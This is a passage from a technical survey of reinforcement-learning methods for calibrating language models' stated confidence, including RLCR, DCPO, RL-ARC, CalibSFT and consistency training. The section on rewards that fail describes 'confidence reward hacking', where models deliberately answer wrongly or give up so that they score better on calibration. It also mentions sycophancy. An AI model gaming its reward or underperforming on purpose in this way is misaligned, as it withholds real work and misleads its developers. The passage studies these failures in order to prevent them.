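Damani and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems from the Big-Math dataset. They kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check reliably. After RLCR, the model's analyses of its solutions were generic and rarely mentioned particular steps.

One variant adds a short stage of supervised training before RLCR to try to improve the analyses. The base model wrote solutions to 500 problems, and a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, analyzed each solution without stating a confidence level. The base model was then trained on both the solutions and the analyses. The table shows averages over three sets of mathematics problems and five other question sets.

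| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other tasks | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Correctness only, second model as judge | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

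Without the warm-up, RLCR matched the second model's ECE on mathematics but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The warm-up closed that gap, but accuracy on the other tasks fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

When Damani and colleagues read the model's replies, they found that after the warm-up it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. They had first suspected that the warm-up had made the model forget what it knew. Adding a line to the prompt that warned the model not to do this on non-mathematical questions raised accuracy to 49.8%. It also raised ECE to 0.21, so part of the warm-up's apparent advantage in calibration had come with the wrong final answers.

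RLCR doesn't improve calibration on every set of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the correctness-only model was already right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.05, while RLCR's was 0.12. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a rival method called CARE, found that RLCR's confidences on Big-Math were heavily concentrated at the high end, with hardly any very low values. RLCR had a better ECE than CARE on familiar problems, but not on new tasks.

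### Separating the reward from the written analysis

RLCR changes both the reward and what the model writes. To separate these effects, Damani and colleagues prompted the RLCR model to skip its analysis and the correctness-only model to write one.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Tokens per reply | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR with analysis | 62.1% | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
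| RLCR without analysis | 61.7% | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness only with analysis | 62.3% | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness only without analysis | 63.0% | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The reward accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. When neither model wrote an analysis, ECE was 0.09 after RLCR and 0.37 after correctness-only training. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its answer lowered its ECE by only 0.03. A developer who wants short replies can therefore leave out the analysis and keep most of the benefit. However, the RLCR model wrote analyses throughout training, so the comparison doesn't show how well calibrated a model would be if it had never written any.

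Damani and colleagues also tested whether the analyses contain useful information. They trained some classifiers to predict whether an answer was right from the RLCR model's text, with the stated confidence removed, and others from the correctness-only model's text. With 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, the classifiers given the analyses did better. With 7 billion, the two kinds performed about equally well, apparently because a large enough model can detect signs of error from the solution alone. CREDO's calibration also hardly depended on its written analysis.

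### Weighting votes by confidence

Majority voting improves accuracy by sampling several responses and taking the most common answer, but it counts a guess as much as a well-supported answer. The model's stated confidence can serve as a weight for each vote. Suppose three runs answer "1923" with confidences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and two answer "1924" with 0.6 and 0.5. A plain vote chooses 1923 by three to two, while a weighted vote chooses 1924 by 1.1 to 0.8.

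A program could also take the response with the highest confidence, but then a single overconfident run can override many others. If four runs give the same answer at 0.6 confidence each and a fifth gives a different answer at 0.9, this method picks the fifth run's answer, whereas a confidence-weighted vote picks the answer the four share, by 2.4 to 0.9.

Damani and colleagues compared these rules using the model they had trained on HotpotQA. Averaged over the seven question sets, the confidence-weighted vote was more accurate than a plain vote, the single most confident response, and two rules that used the probability of the generated text instead of stated confidence. The weights require no extra sampling, because the model already writes them.

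### Consistency of the stated confidence

Damani and colleagues tested the model's consistency in two ways. In one test, they kept the solution and answer fixed and had the model write its analysis and confidence repeatedly. The confidences had a low standard deviation on most questions across the seven sets, and averaging them lowered the Brier score slightly. In the other test, the model worked through each question from scratch 16 times, and its confidence varied noticeably more. This is reasonable because a new line of reasoning may lead to a different answer or give better grounds for the same one.

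The other test used the rule that probabilities of rival answers can't add up to more than 1. The model answered a question several times, and a program averaged the confidences for each distinct answer and added up the averages:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar q_k\le 1$$

Suppose ten runs give "French" six times with an average confidence of 0.5, "Italian" three times with 0.3, and "American" once with 0.2. These average confidences sum to 1. If the model's confidence were 100% in every run, they would sum to 3.

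On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's sums clustered tightly around 1. On the unfamiliar question sets, they exceeded 1, so the model gave too much total confidence to answers that contradict each other. The correctness-only model's sums were much further above 1.

The test detects inconsistency only when the model gives more than one answer. A model that repeats one false answer with 100% confidence in every run has a sum of 1 and passes. In each run, the model also has no access to its answers from the other runs, so nothing makes it divide its confidence among them. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on RLCR to train models that give several answers at once.

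### Scoring confidence without paying for correctness

Two earlier methods use reinforcement learning to improve stated confidence but don't reward correctness separately. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, have the model answer first and then hold the answer fixed while it chooses a confidence from 0 to 10. After conversion to a number $q$ between 0 and 1, the reward before rescaling is the logarithmic score:

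$$R=\begin{cases}\ln q & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \ln(1-q) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

A program keeps the reported confidence $q$ slightly away from 0 and 1 because $\ln 0$ is undefined. If the answer has a 40% chance of being right, reporting 0.4 gives an average reward of −0.67, while reporting 0.9 gives −1.42. Because training affects only the confidence, the model can't raise its reward by giving worse answers.

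Rewarding Doubt trained a low-rank adapter for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A trained probe had a slightly lower ECE of 0.019 but a lower AUROC of 0.817. The probe also had the lower ECE on the four other models tested. For Qwen2.5-7B, for example, ECE was 0.099 with the probe and 0.130 with Rewarding Doubt.

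Rewarding Doubt did better than the probe on new tasks, but it did not improve calibration on all of them. On MedQA's medical questions, ECE fell from the original model's 0.448 to 0.115, compared with 0.210 for the probe. On CommonsenseQA, ECE rose slightly after training, from 0.282 to 0.293, although AUROC improved from 0.543 to 0.639.

SaySelf starts with supervised training. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 replies to each of 90,000 HotpotQA questions, grouped them by meaning, and discarded questions for which no group's sampled reply was right. The confidence target was the share of replies in the right group, rounded to a number from 1 to 10. GPT-4 compared the groups and wrote, in the first person, an explanation of what the model was unsure about. After learning from these examples, the model went through reinforcement learning with the reward

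$$R=1-2(y-q)^2$$

A Brier score reward is higher when the squared error between the model's stated confidence and the answer's correctness is smaller, whether the answer is right or wrong. A model that has a 40% chance of being right and reports 40% confidence receives 0.52 on average. A model that gives a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence receives 1, the same reward as for a certainly right answer with 100% confidence.

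The calibration results for SaySelf are hard to compare with those for other methods. Xu and colleagues call their measure ECE, but they average the absolute difference between confidence and outcome for each answer, without grouping answers into bins. Even a calibrated model can look badly miscalibrated on this measure. In Li and colleagues' comparison with ConfTuner, SaySelf improved calibration only slightly.

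Damani and colleagues also tested whether rewarding correctness and calibration together works better than training for them one after the other. They further trained the correctness-only model with a Brier reward applied only to its analysis and confidence. On HotpotQA, its accuracy was 62.0%, almost the same as RLCR's 62.1%, and its ECE was 0.08, compared with RLCR's 0.03. AUROC differed more, at 0.53 compared with RLCR's 0.69. Damani and colleagues suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other, or that correctness-only training leaves a model a poor starting point for further training. The second explanation is plausible because Rewarding Doubt started from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and reached a high AUROC, though the two experiments used different models and questions.

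## When calibration rewards reduce accuracy or fail to train

RLCR's reward favours an honest attempt at every question, but a small change to its formula can make deliberate mistakes pay better. Suppose a developer wants better calibration and doubles the Brier penalty:

$$R=y-2(q-y)^2$$

If the answer is right with probability $p$ and the model honestly writes $q=p$, its expected reward is now

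$$p-2p(1-p)=p(2p-1)$$

which is negative when $p$ is below 0.5. An honest attempt with a 40% chance of being right earns −0.08 on average. A model that writes "Unknown" with 0% confidence earns 0, because its answer counts as wrong and its confidence is perfect. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They warn that developers may miss it, because a model can give up on some questions while its overall accuracy keeps rising.

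### Rewards that can't be gamed

Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues prove that honest confidence is always a best choice, and that deliberate errors never pay better, exactly when three conditions hold:

1. $f'(q)/(q-1)$ and $g'(q)/q$ are the same function, $h(q)$.
2. $h(q)$ is never positive.
3. As confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one: $f(0)\ge g(0)$.

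The first two conditions ensure that honest confidence, $q=p$, maximizes the expected reward. Under them, the expected reward changes with $q$ at the rate $(q-p)\,h(q)$, so it can't fall before $q$ reaches $p$ or rise afterwards. The third condition ensures that, when confidence is honest, a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward. The expected reward then changes with $p$ at the rate $f(p)-g(p)$. Higher confidence never lowers $f$ or raises $g$, so if this rate isn't negative at $p=0$, it isn't negative anywhere.

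Correctness-only training meets all three conditions with $h=0$, but it gives the same reward whatever confidence the model states. Training calibration as well requires $h<0$.

If the Brier penalty has weight $k$, then $h=-2k$, $f(0)=1-k$ and $g(0)=0$, so the reward is safe only for $k$ up to 1. RLCR uses $k=1$, the largest safe weight. A logarithmic penalty is unsafe at any weight, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. A developer can make it safe by reducing the weight and keeping confidence away from 0 and 1. For example, with a weight of $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19, the reward is safe if confidence never goes below 1/203, or about 0.5%.

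Averaging the penalty scheme for abstention over its thresholds $t$, as Wu and colleagues did, also produces safe rewards. If the model answers at every threshold below its stated confidence and abstains at the others, weighting the thresholds by any non-negative $w(t)$ for which the integrals are finite gives

$$f(q)=\int_0^q w(t)\,dt,\qquad g(q)=-\int_0^q w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

Weights of $2(1-t)$ give RLCR's reward. Equal weights give $f(q)=q$ and $g(q)=q+\ln(1-q)$, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. The hybrid gives high thresholds more weight than RLCR does, so it penalizes confident errors much more. A wrong answer with 99% confidence loses 3.6 points under the hybrid and 0.98 under RLCR. Conversely, every reward that meets the three conditions is an average of this kind plus a constant for right answers and a constant for wrong answers, where the first constant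 is at least as large as the second.

### Deliberate errors in practice

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward on two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath, and on HotpotQA questions from which they had removed two paragraphs at random. The table gives percentage accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | Altered HotpotQA |
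|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95 / 75 / 32 | 53 / 39 / 42 | 63 / 43 / 21 |
| Brier or log score alone | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Correctness and doubled Brier penalty | 95 / 75 / 32 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 53 / 23 / 10 |
| Correctness and log score, weight 1 | 94 / 70 / 27 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 6 / 2 |
| Correctness and log score, weight 0.19 | 95 / 74 / 31 | 53 / 41 / 43 | 63 / 42 / 21 |
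| RLCR | 95 / 75 / 31 | 51 / 38 / 40 | 63 / 42 / 20 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 95 / 75 / 32 | 33 / 23 / 29 | 61 / 40 / 19 |

With the Brier or log score alone, which pays nothing extra for being right, accuracy fell to practically zero on every dataset.

The altered HotpotQA results fit the theory well. The doubled penalty reduced the model's accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, where its chance of being right is more often below 50%. The log score with weight 1 reduced accuracy more, as expected, because deliberate errors then earn more reward on average for any question the model has less than a 65% chance of answering correctly.

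The mathematics results are harder to explain. On BigMath's hard problems, the model trained only for correctness was right only 32% of the time, yet the doubled penalty hardly changed accuracy. Perhaps the model almost always solves some of these problems and almost never solves the rest, so giving up on the rest would barely lower accuracy.

The same penalty reduced accuracy on DeepMath to zero, even on easy problems. The correctness-only model solved 53% of these, so its chance of being right must have been above 50% on some of them, where an honest attempt would have earned more reward than giving up. The model may have failed in the same way as the puzzle model with a penalty of 20, which stopped answering and then had no differences in reward to learn from. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when hacking occurs.

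The Brier-log hybrid lost accuracy on DeepMath although it meets all three conditions. These conditions describe which behavior earns the most reward once a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but most models start out overconfident. Suppose a model is right half the time but always writes 95%. It earns an average reward of −0.55 under the hybrid and 0.05 under RLCR. Under the hybrid, giving up therefore earns more than trying until the model learns to lower its confidence. This may explain the drop in accuracy, though the experiment doesn't test it.

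### Rewards that lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence

Safe rewards all make honest confidence the best choice, but they can penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Under RLCR, writing either 90% or 50% instead of 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Under the Brier-log hybrid, writing 90% lowers it by 0.13 and writing 50% by only 0.05, so a model that hasn't fully learned how likely it is to be right does better by erring on the low side.

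Tan and colleagues define a family of rewards that favor overconfidence instead, and a number $k$ sets how strongly. At $k=4$, writing 90% in this example reduces the reward by 0.018, while writing 50% reduces it by 0.024. As $k$ grows, these rewards approach correctness-only training, which doesn't punish miscalibration. A second family favors underconfidence and approaches the hybrid as its $k$ grows. As $k$ approaches zero, both families approach RLCR, which lies between the two extremes.

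Across the four datasets and three small models, overconfidence was generally highest after correctness-only training and lower with rewards nearer the hybrid. Qwen3-4B on DeepMath was the exception, which the researchers attribute to its many responses that broke the required format.

A developer who considers overconfidence more harmful than underconfidence could choose a reward between RLCR and the hybrid. The DeepMath results suggest choosing one that is not close to the hybrid. A version with $k=4$ on the underconfident side kept DeepMath accuracy at 49%, 36% and 39%, slightly below RLCR's.

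### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict during training

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that a single reward for both goals is the wrong approach, because the two pull the weights in opposing directions. Their proof considers one question. Let $c$ be the model's average confidence over its possible responses, $q$ the confidence of a single response, $y$ whether that response is right, and $\ell$ the calibration loss. The agreement between the update that raises accuracy and the one that improves calibration is

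$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(y,q)$$

If the model is overconfident, raising $c$ increases the loss, so the derivative is positive. If right responses also tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, the covariance is positive too, which makes the expression negative. Making right responses more common then raises average confidence, but calibration requires lowering it.

This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof that RLCR's best policy is both accurate and calibrated, because accuracy and calibration can interfere with each other during training even if the same policy is best for both.

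The proof also has a weakness in that it treats the accuracy inside the calibration loss as a fixed target. Suppose a model is right half the time, with a confidence of 0.9 in right responses and 0.7 in wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.80, which is 0.30 too high. If training raises accuracy to 60% and those two confidence levels stay the same, average confidence rises to 0.82. The gap grows to 0.32 when measured against the old accuracy of 50%, but shrinks to 0.22 when measured against the new accuracy, so the more accurate model is also better calibrated.

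Under RLCR's full reward, a right answer always earns between 0 and 1 and a wrong one between −1 and 0, so for a question considered alone, the average update can't make right answers less likely.

Interference can still arise in individual updates. Suppose a model gives two correct responses to a question, one with a confidence of 0.9 and the other with 0.3. Under RLCR, they receive rewards of 0.99 and 0.51, and subtracting the average of 0.75 leaves the second with −0.24. Training then makes everything in the second response less likely, including its sound reasoning, even though its only flaw was low confidence.

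DCPO, from Ma and colleagues, prevents this by giving each part of a response its own reward. The reasoning and answer tokens receive the ordinary reward for correctness. The confidence tokens receive $-|q-t|$, where the target $t$ combines individual outcome and average accuracy, as CREDO's does. In the example, the second response's reasoning would get no penalty.

Separating the rewards also removes the incentive for deliberate errors, because the reasoning tokens get no reward when the answer is wrong. However, DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule. In the CREDO example, the targets are 0.875 for six right responses and 0.375 for two wrong ones. A model that can't tell which of its responses are right minimizes its average difference from these targets by always writing 0.875, although its accuracy is 75%. The paper's proof that DCPO leads to calibrated confidence assumes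 a strictly proper rule, so it doesn't cover the reward the researchers used.

In tests with Qwen3-8B on five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. RLCR had a similar ECE of 0.139 but an accuracy of only 56.5%, which was 3.9 points below the 60.4% of the correctness-only model. Most of that 3.9-point gap may come from the output format, because the correctness-only model's accuracy fell to 57.4% when the prompt also asked it to write a confidence, as the RLCR model had to. Two of the five sets come from a competition with only 30 problems a year, so a single problem changes the accuracy for one year by 3.3 points.

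The better evidence for DCPO comes from testing a version that kept its targets but didn't separate the rewards. Accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. On three sets of programming problems, DCPO's average accuracy (51.5%) matched the correctness-only model's (51.4%), while RLCR's was 48.2%.

Other studies don't find a consistent loss of accuracy. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, the same Qwen3-8B model averaged 65.3% on eight sets of mathematics problems after RLCR, 64.7% after DCPO and 64.2% after correctness-only training. Damani and colleagues also found almost no loss, while Fan and colleagues found a loss of 2.4 points. A combined reward can therefore reduce accuracy, but it doesn't always do so.

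### Adding confidence in the reasoning

Instead of separating the rewards, Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, add a term to RLCR's reward. The model writes one confidence in its answer, $q$, and another in its reasoning, $r$. The reward subtracts

$$\begin{cases}\lambda_1(q-r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \lambda_2\,r^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are constants. The first line discourages high confidence in an answer that the model reached by reasoning it doubts. The second penalises confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. No program checks the reasoning itself, so a model can avoid the first penalty by writing the same number twice.

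The table shows averages over six sets of math problems, after training on Big-Math, and over six other question sets. The Llama model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Model and training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
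| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, correctness only | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama-8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

RL-ARC had a lower ECE than RLCR in every comparison and recovered some of the lost accuracy. The Llama model lost 7.4 points on mathematics with RLCR and 2.8 with RL-ARC.

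Part of the improvement in ECE may come from a bias built into the reward. If both constants equal $\lambda$, the best answer confidence works out as

$$q=\frac{p}{1+\lambda\,p(1-p)}$$

With $\lambda=1$, a model that is right half the time gets the highest reward by stating 40% confidence. Smaller constants reduce the shift, but some underconfidence still maximises the reward whenever both are above zero. This underconfidence helps a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, but does not make it better at recognising its errors. Discrimination barely changed for Qwen2.5-7B, whose AUROC on the other tasks was 0.54 with either method, but improved for Qwen3-8B, from 0.66 to 0.69.

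Lee and Lee also tested each term separately on Qwen2.5-7B. On the other tasks, using only the penalty for wrong answers gave an ECE of 0.15 and an accuracy of 47.1%. Using only the term for right answers gave an ECE of 0.21, no better than RLCR, but the highest accuracy of the versions tested, 47.5%. In theory, neither term alone changes which answer confidence is best, so the penalty must have lowered ECE through how training proceeds, not through the bias in the formula.

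### Overconfidence from the training algorithm

A sound reward can still produce an overconfident model if the training algorithm distorts it. GRPO normally divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, a step that Damani and colleagues left out. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this step can make a model overconfident when it predicts events that depend on chance.

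In their setting, the model predicts the probability of an event and receives the logarithmic score as its reward. Suppose the event happens 70% of the time, and the model samples two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows the reward for 0.9 minus the average reward for the two predictions.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without division | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
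| After dividing by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without division, the large loss when the event doesn't happen outweighs the frequent small gains, so training correctly discourages a prediction of 0.9. Division makes the gain and the loss the same size. Since 0.9 scores better than 0.7 in seven cases out of ten, training now favours it. The same happens with the Brier score, because after division, training with groups of two favours whichever prediction scores better more often.

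In larger groups, dividing rewards by their spread doesn't equalise them completely, but the bias remains. As the model's predictions rise above 0.5, rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the gain. This makes the predictions more extreme, which strengthens the bias.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. With ordinary GRPO, the model learned to predict either 0.01 or 0.99 for every category, and its ECE was 0.239. Without the division by the standard deviation, its ECE was 0.002. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from real experiments. ECE was 0.292 with ordinary GRPO and 0.036 without the division, while accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and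 68%. PPO and RLOO, which don't divide by the standard deviation, also produced well-calibrated models.

Unlike in this setting, each response in RLCR has its own answer, so a group can contain both right and wrong ones. But the same distortion can arise when every answer in a group is right. If half the responses state 80% confidence and half 90%, their rewards are 0.96 and 0.99. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns this difference of 0.03 into a gap of 2, which pushes the model strongly towards higher confidence. Tests that run RLCR with ordinary GRPO may therefore make it look more overconfident than the version Damani and colleagues trained.

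### Too few confidence values to learn from

Even with a sound reward and an unbiased algorithm, a model can learn only from the confidences it writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examined Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any calibration training. All three usually wrote one of a few high values, whether their answers were right or wrong, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5.

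Training has few chances to reward a confidence value that the model rarely writes. If a model writes a confidence of 30% in one response out of a thousand, only about 3% of groups of 32 responses include that value. Averaged over many groups, the slope for a value is proportional to its probability, as with ConfTuner's loss. Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of being right, and the model writes a confidence of 95% in 98% of its responses, 50% in another 1%, and 20% in the remaining 1%. Under the Brier score, the slope for 20%, the correct value, is 0.0055. If the model wrote the three values equally often, the slope would be 0.073, about 13 times as steep.

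Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE but didn't improve its AUROC. The model had shifted probability among a few common values without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

CalibSFT adds a supervised stage before reinforcement learning to give the model a wider range of confidences:

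1. The model answers each training question 50 times.
2. A program gives each response a mixed target like DCPO's, with equal weight on the two parts. The average target still equals the model's accuracy on the question.
3. The program selects equal numbers of responses for every target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. The model trains on the confidence in every selected response, but on the reasoning and answer only if the answer is right. It can then learn what low confidence looks like without copying bad solutions.

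Reinforcement learning follows with its usual reward. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average results on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
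| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.782 | 44.0% | 0.324 | 0.681 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.104 | 0.851 | 44.8% | 0.173 | 0.728 |

CalibSFT improved ECE and AUROC without lowering accuracy, both for these two methods and for three other reinforcement learning methods. The supervised stage alone left accuracy on mathematics well below that of the other methods, and its AUROC on the other tasks was lower than with correctness-only training.

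The benefit of CalibSFT also depended on how finely the model could state its confidence. When RLCR used whole percentages, CalibSFT lowered ECE on mathematics by more than 0.05. When the model could write only "low", "medium" or "high", ECE fell by 0.018, from 0.177 to 0.159. On the other tasks, even the best combination with whole percentages had an ECE of 0.17, so a finer scale didn't solve the problem of calibration on unfamiliar questions.

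## Training and repairing for consistency

The calibration rewards described so far compare a response with the right answer, but not with the model's answers to related questions. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and, when asked separately, gives its denial 0.5. If such claims are true 60% of the time, the two Brier scores add up to 0.50 on average. A model that gives 0.7 and 0.3 has the same average total, although its probabilities add up to 1, so a reward that adds up separate scores doesn't favor the consistent model. Such a reward ensures consistency only if the model reaches the best possible pair, 0.6 and 0.4, and it can't be computed when the outcome is unknown.

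### Scoring groups of answers

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many familiar failures go uncorrected for this reason. A sycophantic model, which agrees with whatever the user seems to believe, can give a reasonable-looking reply in every conversation, so people can notice the fault only by comparing its replies to users with opposite views.

They propose training on groups of related questions $x_1,\dots,x_n$. A function $\phi$ returns 0 if the model's answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ fit together and −1 if they don't, and training raises its average:

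$$\mathbb E_{y_i\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)}\bigl[\phi(x_{1:n},\,y_{1:n})\bigr]$$

$\phi$ checks that the model's answers to two wordings of a question mean the same thing, or that the model doesn't accept both of two contradictory claims. Another language model can run these checks, because spotting a contradiction is easier than writing a consistent answer.

A model could get a perfect score by refusing every question. Pres and colleagues therefore combine $\phi$ with an ordinary objective $\mathcal L(\theta)$, such as the log probability of known right answers, in one of three ways:

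- A hard constraint maximises $\mathcal L(\theta)$ only over weights with which the model never contradicts itself, so that $\mathbb E[\phi]=0$.
- An added penalty maximises $\mathcal L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E[\phi]$, where $\lambda$ sets how much of the ordinary objective the developer will give up for consistency.
- A projection finds the consistent distribution of answers $q$ that is closest to the model's own and pulls the model towards it, by maximising $\mathcal L(\theta)-\min_q \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$. (The paper has a plus sign before the distance, which would push the model away from consistency and is presumably a slip.)

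Suppose a model replies "true" to a claim in 70% of runs and "true" to its denial in 50%. If the replies are independent, they contradict each other half the time, so the average of $\phi$ is −0.5. With $\lambda=0.2$, the penalty is 0.1. The projection removes the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest, which gives the claim a probability of 0.7 and its denial 0.3.

Whether $\phi$ compares sampled replies or stated probabilities matters a lot for uncertainty. A model that says "true" to a claim in 70% of runs and to its denial in 30% obeys the rules of probability, yet two separate replies, one to each, contradict each other 42% of the time. To bring this contradiction rate to zero, the model would have to give the same answer in every run, which would ruin the calibration of its sampled confidence. Penalising the squared gap between 1 and the sum of the probabilities the model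 states for the claim and its denial avoids this problem.

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) applies a group reward to models that judge a case against several rules. A model's verdict on the whole set should follow from its verdicts on the individual rules, so the reward compares the overall verdict with two answers per rule that a frozen copy of the model gave in separate calls before training. Because these answers are fixed, the model can't earn reward by changing them, but any errors in them also remain. In preliminary tests of supervised training, the models contradicted themselves so often that collecting consistent examples took a lot of computation, and the training generalized poorly to new scenarios.

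### Which checks need the right answer

Pres and colleagues treat calibration as agreement between a model's description of itself and its behaviour. The model forecasts its chance $q$ of answering a question correctly, then answers it $N$ times. With $a_i=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the consistency function is

$$\phi_{\text{cal}}=\text{score}\Bigl(q,\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\Bigr)$$

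where "score" is a proper scoring rule. If the forecast is 0.9 and 12 of 20 answers are right, the forecast is 0.3 too high. Marking the 20 answers requires an answer key or another outside source, because the model's replies don't show which of them are right. To check agreement across paraphrases, a program needs only the replies.

They classify RLCR as an example of the added penalty. But RLCR's reward compares each confidence with the outcome of one reply, so it doesn't score a group of replies.

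*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model to describe its own behavior without checking the description against outside facts. The model learns to write out flips of 100 named coins, with chances of heads between 0.1 and 0.9, and must also state each coin's chance of heads. The reward is the log probability of the model's own flips under the stated chance. If a run of 100 flips has 70 heads, stating 0.7 gives a reward of −61.1 and stating 0.5 gives −69.3. The reward is highest when the stated chance matches the model's flips, even if the coin it learned from had a different bias. On factual questions, a similar reward would teach a model to state its sampled confidence, much as training on faithful hedges does.

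### The nearest consistent pair

A program can also repair contradictory probabilities without changing the model. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026), the repair averages the probability $q_A$ of a claim with 1 minus the probability of its denial:

$$\hat q_A=\frac{q_A+(1-q_{\text{not }A})}{2}$$

For 0.7 and 0.5, this gives 0.6 for the claim and so 0.4 for the denial. The table shows the sum of the two Brier scores.

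| | Before: 0.7 and 0.5 | After: 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| A is false | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The sum falls by 0.02 whether the claim is true or false, for a geometric reason. If each pair of probabilities is a point on a graph, the consistent pairs form a straight line through both possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The repair moves the point to this line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, this reduces the squared distance to either outcome by the squared length of the move, $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.02$.

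The guarantee applies only to the sum of the two scores. If A is true, the score for A worsens from 0.09 to 0.16, while the score for its denial improves. The repaired probability may also be far from calibrated. If only 20% of such claims are true, 0.6 is still 0.4 too high.

### Ten checks on forecasts

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts by 2024 models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, against ten consistency rules. One rule is that the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1. Another is that the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both A and B.

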